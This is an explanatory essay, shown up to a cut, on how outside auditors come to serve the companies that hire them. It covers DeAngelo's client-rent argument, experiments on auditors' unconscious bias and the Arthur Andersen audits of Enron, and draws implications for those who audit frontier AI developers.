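# Auditor capture in finance and what it means for auditors of AI models

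## What outside auditors do and who hires them

An outside auditor examines a company's records, products or practices and reports a conclusion to people who cannot examine them themselves. The most familiar kind is the accounting firm that checks a listed company's yearly accounts. Credit rating agencies do a related job, judging how likely a borrower is to repay. More recently, a few organisations, many of which call themselves evaluators or assessors, have begun to check the models and safety practices of artificial intelligence (AI) developers. In all three fields the company being examined usually chooses its examiner, and in the two older ones it usually pays the examiner as well. Auditor capture occurs when the auditor's judgement comes to serve that company rather than the people who rely on the report, whether or not anyone intended it.

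### Three parties and one body of evidence

A company holds evidence that it cannot or will not publish, such as ledgers, customer contracts, loan files or the training records of an AI model. Lenders, shareholders and customers still have to decide whether to trust the company. Its own word does not help them much, since a dishonest company would also say that all is well. An auditor addresses this problem by studying the evidence in confidence and publishing only a conclusion.

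*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants worldwide from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines three roles. A "practitioner" gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion, a "responsible party" answers for what is being examined, and "intended users" are the people whose confidence the conclusion should raise. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) adds that at least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, so a check that a company commissions purely for its own information is a different service.

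The IAASB also defines an "engaging party", meaning whoever hires the practitioner. The three-party structure does not require the engaging party to be the audited company, and ICAEW describes engagements in which the users sign the contract. In corporate auditing, however, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and can dismiss it. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that such auditors are dependent and that calling them independent is false. One can dispute that conclusion, but POGO is right about who hires the auditor.

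U.S. law holds that an auditor's first loyalty is to the people who rely on the audit, not to the company that hired it. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the U.S. tax authority wanted an accounting firm's working papers on its client, the oil company Amerada Hess. A lower court had protected the papers, much as courts protect a lawyer's. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because a lawyer must present the client's case in the best light, whereas an auditor acts as a "public watchdog" and owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. The Court did not expect companies to respond by hiding information from their auditors, because an auditor who met with such secrecy would have to qualify its opinion, and responsible managers would not risk that. This reasoning assumes that an auditor would actually issue a qualified opinion on the company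 that hired it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of American listed companies. Its *AS 1000* (2024) requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if it is free from bias, and independent in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think it capable of impartial judgement. The standard covers appearance because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, but anyone can ask about its contracts and shareholdings. Charging an ordinary audit fee evidently doesn't make an auditor fail the appearance test, since otherwise hardly any listed company could have an independent auditor.

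### An opinion, a forecast and a judgement of safety

In a financial audit, the company's management prepares the accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly, "in all material respects", under a set of accounting rules. (An error is material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts.) The accounts concern the past, the rules are written down, and the opinion takes one of a few standard forms. If the auditor finds the accounts fair, the opinion is unqualified, or "clean". Otherwise the auditor can issue a qualified opinion, making an exception for some matter; an adverse opinion, rejecting the accounts; or a disclaimer, declining to judge them. A clean opinion does not guarantee that the business is healthy.

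A credit rating agency assigns a grade that forecasts how likely a borrower or a security is to default, which makes its mistakes harder to identify. One default does not prove a high grade wrong, because a high grade means that defaults should be rare, not impossible. Testing the forecast requires the record of many similar securities over several years, and by then the agency has long since collected its fee. The seller of the security pays that fee, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.

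AI audits are newer and less settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition so far, covering audits of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable available. Under this definition, an auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor might examine a model's behaviour, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack, or the developer's safeguards, such as its protection against theft of the model.

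That definition combines two jobs that the IAASB separates. In an attestation engagement, someone else does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result, as in a financial audit. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. An AI auditor who tries to break a model's safeguards is doing direct work, and so has to decide what to try, how hard to try and what counts as a failure. Accountants have an established body of rules to measure against, whereas Brundage and colleagues would have AI auditors use the developer's own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. These criteria are looser and leave more to the auditor's discretion.

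The findings of an AI audit also go out of date quickly. Last year's accounts do not change after the auditor signs them, but a developer can change a model or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

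### What reasonable assurance promises

Financial auditors provide "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance. They reach it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong, to "an appropriately low level". The definition gives no percentage for "high" or "low". The IAASB also recognises limited assurance, for which the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests a material misstatement. This is a much weaker claim than saying the accounts are fair, though the two may sound alike to a casual reader.

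Readers are most likely to expect too much of an audit when it comes to deliberate fraud. Auditors must seek reasonable assurance that financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from fraud or honest error. But the PCAOB's *AS 2401* describes several ways the search for fraud can fail. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in forgery. Senior managers can override the controls that the auditor tests. Several employees can tell the same false story, or an outside party colluding with management can confirm something untrue. Procedures that work well for finding mistakes may miss fraud by people who know the procedures and plan around them. The PCAOB therefore accepts that even a properly planned and performed audit may miss a material fraud.

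Auditors still have to look for fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, stresses in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that auditors are gatekeepers and that considering fraud is part of their job. They owe a serious search but don't guarantee its success. This makes failure hard to judge afterwards, because a missed fraud doesn't prove that the audit was bad, and an auditor who did a bad one can always claim that the client lied.

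AI auditing has no equivalent settled standard. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the developer's word. They place the best current practice at the first level, where auditors rely on it most, and set the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, which is more than the PCAOB asks of accountants. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

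### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The standard evidence on how often auditors bring fraud to light is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The three economists began with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed suits that looked frivolous, including those that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. These remain allegations because such cases nearly always settle without any admission of wrongdoing. The economists then read roughly 800 news items per case to identify who first prompted the revelation. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

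In 64 of the cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem. Outsiders and ordinary employees account for the other 152.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
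| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% |

Auditors' share of detections is even lower, at about 7%, when the economists weight each case by the size of its fines and settlements. The exact share depends on the sample and coding (it was 14% in a 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues), but auditors are not the main detectors in any version. Auditors and employees were the only two groups that got most of their information from inside the company, so lack of access does not seem to be the auditors' main problem.

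The study covers only frauds that became public, though, so 10.5% is not the rate at which auditors catch fraud. The data omit cases where an auditor made a client correct its books before publication, as well as frauds that nobody ever found. The figure therefore probably understates how often auditors catch fraud, by an unknown amount.

Half of the 16 auditors who did speak up lost the client, usually within the year. When another outsider exposed the fraud, about 15% of auditors lost the account, and among large companies generally the yearly figure was about 5%. Dyck and colleagues did not find that whistleblowing auditors won significantly more new business to make up for the loss. Sixteen cases is a small number, and a company in a scandal may have several reasons for changing its auditor. But the comparison with other fraudulent companies partly accounts for those reasons, and it suggests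 that exposing a client costs an auditor money.

Rewards also seem to matter for other people who detect fraud. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government is a large customer, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

The auditors' share rose from 6% for frauds that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American audit reform of July 2002, to 24% for those that ended afterwards. The economists link the rise to a new auditing standard on fraud, approved that October. However, the later group contains only 38 cases, and the standard was introduced around the same time as the Act and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The data are not enough to determine which of these caused the rise.

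### Incompetence, deception and capture

Auditors miss frauds for different reasons, which a count of missed frauds does not show. Some auditors lack the skill to recognise the signs of fraud, and better training or staffing would help. Others are able and willing but are deceived by a good forgery, and they need evidence from a source that the company does not control. And some have a reason not to look, or not to report what they saw, because they cannot bear to lose the client. Only this last failure is capture. Changing who hires and pays the auditor would address its root cause, but not the root causes of the other two.

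When an auditor accepts a false explanation, it is hard to tell whether the auditor was inexperienced, deceived or unwilling to object. Suppose that an important contract is missing and a subsidiary ledger does not match the main accounts. The PCAOB lists both as possible signs of fraud, while noting that papers get lost and clerks make mistakes. A manager offers an innocent explanation and the auditor accepts it. A novice might accept it because she does not see why the contract matters, and an experienced auditor because the manager produces a convincing fake. A third auditor might have doubts but decide to avoid a dispute that year. The working papers could look much the same in every case. Under PCAOB standards, auditors should not settle for evidence that is "less than persuasive", but they have to judge what is persuasive, and an auditor with a stake in the answer may judge wrongly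 in good faith.

Real failures also combine these causes. A low fee can lead a firm to send inexperienced staff, and a forger can more easily deceive an auditor who is reluctant to check documents with the bank. Asking how much capture contributed to a failure is usually more sensible than asking whether it was the sole cause.

The scandals that dominate this subject are Enron, Wirecard (the German payments company audited by EY), and the mortgage securities that rating agencies graded too highly before 2008. People study these cases because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often paid auditors fail. About 2,400 American companies were large enough for the whistleblower study in 1999 alone, and over nine years it found 216 alleged frauds among companies of that size. Even this comparison yields no failure rate, since nobody knows how many frauds stayed hidden or how many an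 auditor quietly stopped. The scandals are still useful because investigators and courts forced the disclosure of files, fee records and correspondence that normally stay confidential, which lets readers follow an auditor's decisions one at a time.

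## How dependence on a client changes an auditor's judgement

An auditor who finds a serious error in a client's accounts may lose the client by reporting it. Economists have mostly treated whether to report it as a choice, in which the auditor weighs the profit from keeping the client against the risk of getting caught. Some psychologists think few auditors ever make that choice knowingly, because the wish to keep the client has already affected what they notice. The disagreement matters in practice because penalties work best on people who know they are risking them.

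### DeAngelo's argument about client rent

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. If an auditor has an 80% chance of discovering a breach and a 50% chance of reporting what it discovers, outsiders have a 40% chance of hearing about the breach. Discovery depends largely on the auditor's skill and effort, while reporting depends on how much the auditor would lose by displeasing the client.

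In another paper from the same year, DeAngelo explained why displeasing a client is expensive, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor's costs are highest in the first year, while it learns how the company works. Any rival would have to learn the same things, so the incumbent can later charge somewhat more than its own costs and still keep the client. Auditors bidding for a new client know this, and competition drives them to give away the later profits in advance by bidding less than the first year will cost them, a practice called low-balling.

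Suppose an audit costs the auditor 150 in the first year and 100 in each later year. The auditor expects to stay for five more years and can charge 110 in each, because the company would rather pay a slightly high fee than deal with the disruption of changing auditors. Those five years bring a total profit of 50, so bidders will charge as little as 100 for the first year, at a loss of 50. Ignoring interest, the auditor breaks even over all six years. After the first year, however, the auditor has already taken the loss, and the company can take away the future profit of 50 by changing auditors.

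The client rent is the present value of what an auditor expects to gain from keeping one client. Economists call it a client-specific quasi-rent. It can come from consulting work as well as audit fees, and an auditor who takes no fee can depend on continued access to the client in the same way.

The rent gives the company bargaining power over its auditor. But DeAngelo argued that rents can also keep an auditor honest if it has enough clients. An auditor who covers up for one client may lose the others when the cover-up is discovered, so the rents from those other clients act as a "collateral bond" against cheating. A large firm has a bigger bond and depends less on any single client, so DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

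Simunic and Stein were not fully convinced, because nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing and they found some links in the argument vague, especially the one between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach. The learning curve may not be essential, though, because *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* derives both low-balling and impaired independence from variation in the cost and quality of audits, without assuming an outside cost of switching. It also tests the model in laboratory markets.

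Outsiders also can't tell from the fee alone how much rent an auditor stands to lose, because an unusually high fee doesn't necessarily mean a large rent. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) cites research by Doogar and colleagues in which high fees persisted even after companies changed auditors. The researchers inferred that these fees largely reflect the cost of auditing a difficult company, which any auditor would have to bear.

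### A condition for honest reporting

A simple inequality can combine these incentives. It is an illustration constructed for this purpose, not DeAngelo's own model, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that an auditor has found a material error and the company refuses to correct it. The auditor's decision depends on five quantities:

- V is the client rent.
- s is the added chance that the company dismisses the auditor after an adverse report.
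- q is the chance that someone exposes the auditor's concealment.
- L is the liability that the auditor then faces, such as damages and fines.
- R is the value of the business that the auditor then loses elsewhere.

An auditor who conceals the error keeps V unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses V and also suffers L and R. Concealing is therefore worth V − q(V + L + R) on average. An auditor who reports the error avoids liability and keeps its good name, but it has only a 1 − s chance of keeping the client, so reporting is worth (1 − s)V. Comparing the two, the auditor does at least as well by reporting when

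q(V + L + R) ≥ sV.

The left side is the expected cost of concealing and the right side is the expected cost of reporting. Let V = 50, s = 0.6, L = 50 and R = 200. Reporting then costs the auditor 0.6 × 50 = 30, and concealing costs 300 times the chance of exposure, so the two are equal when that chance is 10%. If the chance is 5%, concealing costs 15 and the auditor conceals. If it is 15%, concealing costs 45 and the auditor reports.

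DeAngelo's collateral bond is the R in this inequality. A small firm with no other clients has R = 0, so it would report only if the chance of exposure reached 30%.

Each of the usual remedies changes a different term. Having someone other than the company's managers choose the auditor lowers s, because the managers can then less easily punish an adverse report. Mandatory rotation, a legal limit on how long an auditor may serve the same client, lowers V. Tougher liability rules raise L, and inspections of the auditor's work raise q. The table shows how much each remedy, used alone, would have to change its term before the auditor in the example reports, starting from a 5% chance of exposure.

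| Remedy | Term | Value in the example | Value needed for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | s | 0.6 | 0.3 or less |
| Rotation | V | 50 | about 22.7 or less |
| Tougher liability | L | 50 | 350 or more |
| Inspection | q | 0.05 | 0.10 or more |

Liability has to rise sevenfold because the auditor weights it by the small chance of having to pay. The required changes depend on the starting numbers, so a regulator can't use the table to work out which remedy is cheapest.

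A rotation rule that covered every company would reduce R as well as V, because R consists largely of the rents from other clients. The auditor would be less tempted to please one client but would also have less to lose by cheating. If V falls from 50 to 25 while R stays at 200, the break-even chance of exposure drops from 10% to about 5.5%. If R also halves, to 100, it drops only to about 8.6%.

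The inequality also implies that auditors should become stricter when they are about to leave, because they have little rent left to protect. Aier, Jones and colleagues found that auditors in the last year of an engagement were more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive the coming year, or an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls. Aier and colleagues take this as a sign that departing auditors yield less to pressure. However, the same pattern would appear if companies dropped auditors for giving them harsh opinions.

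### What is known about the real values

The estimate of s is roughly 0.45, which is the rate of client loss that Dyck and colleagues found among whistleblowing auditors minus ordinary yearly turnover. It rests on few cases, so the true value could easily be well above or below that.

Estimating q is harder, because nobody can count the concealments that stayed hidden. Even when a fraud comes out, the auditor often escapes punishment. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17%, and that it was significantly less likely to charge one of the largest firms. As they point out, many of the other auditors may have done nothing wrong, and the largest firms may simply do better audits. Investors can also sue when the SEC does not act. But an auditor who conceals a fraud is caught only if the fraud becomes public and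 someone then shows that the auditor knew. If the chance of the first were 30%, and the chance of the second given that were 17%, q would be about 5%.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

The inequality describes an auditor who knows about an error and decides what to do. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, doubt that this is how most failures happen. They accept that some auditors are corrupt, but they think unconscious bias is far more common. They call the process "moral seduction", a gradual accumulation of pressures that pushes professionals towards a convenient conclusion while they still believe they are objective.

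The argument draws on research into motivated reasoning. People with a stake in a conclusion concentrate on the evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically when they can't ignore it. Much of accounting involves estimates on which competent people can differ, leaving plenty of room for this bias. Moore and colleagues add that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. In an ordinary audit, the company proposes the accounting and the auditor only has to approve it.

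They illustrate how small steps could add up over four years. In the first year, the auditor lets the company keep an accounting practice at the limit of what the rules permit. In the second, the company slightly exceeds that limit, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes that the company will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are actively covering up what they did before. The auditor resembles the one in the inequality only at this stage, when reporting the problem also means confessing to a share in it.

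This account undermines DeAngelo's division between discovering a breach and reporting it. If an auditor's stake in the client affects how she reads the evidence, dependence on the client lowers her chance of discovering a breach as well as her willingness to report it. An auditor who missed a breach for this reason would be telling the truth if she denied concealing it.

Unconscious bias also explains why investigators rarely find written proof. When the SEC held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo that would reveal knowing corruption, and the accounting industry replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by consulting work. As Moore and colleagues observe, an auditor who is unaware of being biased would never write such a memo. But an unbiased auditor wouldn't write one either, so case files alone can't establish how common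 unconscious bias is, and the argument needs experiments.

### Experiments on auditors and on other people

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. On average they were 29 years old and had five years of experience. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a sporting goods chain sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the money as income for the current year, including $840,000 for the lifetime memberships.

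The researchers told half the auditors that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company. All the auditors had to say what the right accounting would be and whether they accepted the company's version. Those working for the company accepted it 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments (p = .037).

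When the auditors gave their own figures, those working for the company again leaned in its favour, by 0.17 on a standardised scale. The paper reports this difference as not significant (p = .081). But its test statistic gives a p-value of about .046, so either the statistic or the reported p-value is probably a misprint.

An eight-point gap is modest, but the experiment applied very little pressure, since nobody met a client or stood to lose a fee. The participants also had reason to be wary of bias, because all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction and closure, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the experiment had no neutral group. Advisers to an investor have good reason to be cautious, so part of the gap may come from their extra strictness rather than from leniency towards the company. The result supports the claim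 that who hires the auditor matters, but it can't show that the auditors were unaware of the influence.

The experiment also did not support a remedy that Moore and colleagues recommended in their 2006 article, which was for auditors to form their own assessment instead of ratifying the company's. Half the auditors gave their own figure before seeing the company's accounting and half gave it afterwards, and the order made no significant difference.

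The researchers ran a second experiment, with 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, to find out whether people believe their own biased judgements. In groups of four, a buyer, a seller and an agent for each negotiated the sale of a fictional company. The agents first advised their own side, then gave the experimenter a private valuation. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation made by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

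Varying the agents' pay had no significant effect on these private valuations. Even agents with a flat $9 fee, who gained nothing from a biased figure, favoured their own side. A third experiment gave every agent a flat fee and varied how well they knew the person they advised. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million compared with $11.3 million), and knowing the client better made no significant difference. Of these agents, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

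These two experiments provide better evidence of unawareness than the one with auditors, because people passed up real money by getting the answer wrong. They are less like auditing, though, because an agent, unlike an auditor, is supposed to take a side, and no participant faced punishment for a false report. Moore and colleagues also concede that some agents may have stuck to their figure to stay consistent with what they had said publicly.

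### What each account implies for deterrence

On the economic account, raising q or L deters concealment, and a large enough penalty makes up for a low chance of exposure. The psychological account gives less reason to rely on penalties, because an auditor who thinks her judgement is sound will not see the penalty as a risk to herself. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* makes this objection to the usual debate, which treats the problem as intentional corruption and so implies that moral appeals or sanctions will solve it.

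Moore and colleagues give another reason for doubt, which applies even to auditors who are aware of the choice they are making. Reporting a problem brings an immediate loss of income and goodwill, while exposure for hiding it is uncertain and may be years away. Research on risky choices suggests that people facing a sure loss often prefer to risk a larger one. The auditor in the example should report once the chance of exposure passes 10%, but if she thinks this way, she will need a higher chance before she reports.

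If bias is the main problem, it makes more sense to change the auditor's position than to threaten her. Moore and colleagues would have a company's audit committee choose the auditor for a fixed term, during which the company could not dismiss the auditor. In the inequality, this sets s to zero for the term and limits V. In the experiments, however, agents favoured whoever had hired them even when they had no money at stake, so reducing the rent may leave some of the bias in place as long as the auditor still sees the company as the client.

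Penalties may still work indirectly. Even if each partner at an accounting firm is blind to her own bias, the firm can deliberately decide how to pay its partners and who reviews their work. A firm that fears a large fine has a reason to set up reviews that catch biased judgements. Such reviews seem to help. In an earlier experiment that Moore and colleagues cite, auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than auditors who felt accountable to others in their own firm. Moore and colleagues read the research as suggesting that the best reviewer is someone whose expertise the auditor respects and whose opinion she can't easily guess. Inspection could have some of the same effect if it came soon enough to influence the auditor's thinking, but inspectors who arrive years later can only affect q.

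### The case that reputation is enough

Defenders of the existing arrangement reply that large audit firms already have too much to lose to risk it for any single client, so further rules would bring costs without much benefit. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats the rents a firm stands to lose as a private safeguard of quality and considers a diverse set of fee-paying clients key to this. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* adds that accounting firms design their organisations and client relationships to protect their independence.

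An audit firm makes decisions through its local offices, which sign the contracts and issue the reports. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) noted that the largest client of each of the Big Five, then the leading audit firms, accounted for less than 0.2% of all the sales that the firm audited. The average client, however, accounted for about 8% of the sales that its local office audited, and some offices had only one listed client. Losing a big client could lead an office to cut jobs and reduce its partners' pay.

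Reynolds and Francis tested whether audit offices were lenient towards their most important clients. They took the 1996 accounts of 6,747 American companies, audited by 499 offices, and picked out 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash. Auditors had given 224 of these a going-concern opinion. After allowing for financial distress and other factors, they found that a company was more likely to receive this warning if it was large relative to the office's other clients. Important clients also had smaller accruals, which are accounting entries that don't correspond to cash paid or received and give managers room to adjust profits. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC as evidence that dependence on large clients does not make auditors lenient.

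This is the best evidence here for the reputation argument, and it counts against the idea that bigger clients always get softer treatment, but it doesn't settle the matter. When a company fails soon after a clean opinion, people ask why the auditor gave no warning, so the q for a missing going-concern opinion is unusually high. A well-hidden fraud may have a much lower q. The study also compared large clients with small ones on the assumption that auditors report objectively on the small ones. A bias that comes from working for the company at all would affect both groups, so this comparison would miss it.

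Reputation also depends on outsiders finding out about bad audits and acting on what they learn. The evidence that they do is uneven:

- Reynolds and Francis cite a study by Wilson and Grimlund in which offices responsible for audits that the SEC judged deficient had more trouble keeping and winning clients than the same firm's other offices. The penalty was real, but it fell mostly on one office and so put less than the whole firm's bond at risk.
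- Brian Daugherty of the University of Wisconsin told Compliance Week that the smallest audit firms suffer most from a bad inspection report and typically lose their clients to other small firms.
- Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. According to the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020), public inspection reports are related to litigation against smaller firms but not necessarily against the Big Four. One of the researchers suggests that lawyers already have other information about large firms, so this doesn't mean that large firms escape lawsuits.
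- Simunic and Stein describe a study of 51 listed companies that moved between the eight largest audit firms of the time and smaller ones. Share prices rose after moves to a large firm and fell after moves away from one, as the reputation argument predicts, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The argument about reputation continued after Enron. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered a critic, Nelson, who in their account wanted to trust the profession and gather more data before reforming it. They thought waiting was riskier than acting. Nelson had a point about the data, since the experiment with professional auditors found only a modest effect and the field evidence was mixed. But more data on large firms as a whole would not resolve a problem with the reputation argument.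 The partner in charge of an audit may depend heavily on one client, while colleagues she has never met bear most of the loss if the firm's name suffers. Her own R could be close to zero, and in the worked example she would then conceal the error unless the chance of exposure was at least 30%. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, but that loss could have disciplined Enron's auditors only if they expected it and cared about it during the audits.

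## Consulting sold to the audited company: Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Arthur Andersen had given Enron's accounts a clean opinion every year. Andersen also sold Enron consulting and internal auditing, and the case became a standard argument for stopping auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Files that investigators later obtained indicate that Andersen had serious doubts about Enron and usually gave way, but it is harder to tell from them whether it gave way because of the consulting work.

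### What Andersen sold to Enron

The fullest account of Andersen's relationship with Enron is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), which draws on over a million pages of subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 Enron directors. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, or $1 million a week. About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999. The Department of Justice's *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, a brief defending Andersen's later conviction, puts the 2000 total at about $58 million.

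Andersen's internal audit work created a different problem from its consulting fees, because it required Andersen to judge its own work. Internal auditors work for management and check whether the company's controls function properly. An outside auditor then has to decide how far to trust those controls. At Enron, Andersen did both jobs, in what the company called "an integrated audit".

Most of Enron's directors saw this as an advantage. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, thought it useful that Andersen helped design the company's most complex transactions from the start. But Lord Wakeham, a chartered accountant on the board, worried that Andersen might be too close to management. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told the subcommittee that the integrated audit was a "terrible idea".

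The audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, mainly by asking Andersen whether it was independent. At the Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no and added that such auditors "would not last very long".

Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, defended the firm with a version of the reputation argument. As CFO reported, he said on television that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and that Enron brought in "a fraction of 1 percent" of its fees. This is consistent with the Senate's figure for Enron's fees, $52 million, which is about half of 1% of $10 billion. But Enron was Andersen's largest American client, according to the Department of Justice, and more than 100 accountants worked on its account. Losing Enron would have mattered far more to them, and to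 David Duncan, the partner who led the team, than to the firm as a whole.

### Keeping debt off the balance sheet

Many of the disputed transactions used special purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's board, explains the accounting rule that made these entities attractive. A company could treat such an entity as separate from itself if an independent owner controlled it and invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets, and if that money stayed at risk throughout. An entity with $100 million in assets therefore needed only $3 million from an independent owner, and could borrow the other $97 million without the debt appearing on Enron's balance sheet. Enron could also record profits from doing business with it.

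An entity called Chewco failed this test. In 1993 Enron had formed JEDI, a $500 million partnership with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron left JEDI's debts off its own balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS's stake so that the fund would invest in a larger partnership, but Enron needed a new partner for JEDI. Andrew Fastow, who became Enron's chief financial officer, picked Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to him, and Enron helped Kopper form Chewco to buy the stake. Chewco did not meet the conditions for an independent owner, so JEDI's debts belonged in Enron's accounts from 1997 on.

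Two years later Fastow proposed to run his own partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron, so he would be negotiating against his own employer. Benjamin Neuhausen, an accounting expert at Andersen, wrote to Duncan that the idea was terrible from a business point of view and involved "conflicts galore". Duncan replied that he agreed, but Andersen would insist on approval from Enron's chief executive, top lawyer and board. Enron easily met this condition. The board approved LJM1 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East.

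Andersen also had to decide whether Fastow controlled the partnership, because the partnership could not count as independent if he did. Fastow argued that he lacked control because the other partners could remove him. Andersen noted that they would need supermajorities in two separate votes to do so. It placed this requirement at "the very upper limit" of what might be acceptable, and then accepted the arrangement.

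In 2000 Enron used LJM2 to create four entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to hedge Enron's investments by paying Enron if the investments lost value. But the Raptors depended largely on Enron's own stock to make those payments. If Enron's shares fell along with its investments, the Raptors would run short of money just when Enron needed it. LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor as the outside investor, but Enron had promised LJM2 about $40 million back within six months. Powers and colleagues concluded that only Enron had a substantial economic stake in these hedges. They estimated that such deals inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion from the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001.

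Andersen was involved in nearly all of this. Powers and colleagues found that it advised Enron extensively on how to structure the transactions, and that it billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. That was a small part of what Enron paid Andersen over those years. But because Andersen had advised on the transactions, it could not reject the accounting without admitting that its own advice had been bad.

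### Warnings inside the firm

Andersen's partners knew that Enron's accounting was risky. The firm's internal reviews for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the "maximum" risk category, partly because of its "form over substance transactions". Andersen shared part of this with Enron's audit committee at a meeting in London in February 1999, in a one-page table that rated several of the company's accounting practices as high risk. Duncan wrote on his notes for the meeting that Andersen was "on board with all of these", but that many "push limits" and that others might take a different view.

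The directors' accounts of these briefings differ from Andersen's. Jaedicke did not remember hearing that the accounting pushed limits, and said that Andersen usually expressed comfort when the committee asked. The lawyer for Thomas Bauer, another partner on the Enron team, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Andersen had described certain areas as pushing limits. Either way, Andersen did not ask Enron to change its practices and kept issuing clean opinions, which were all that investors saw.

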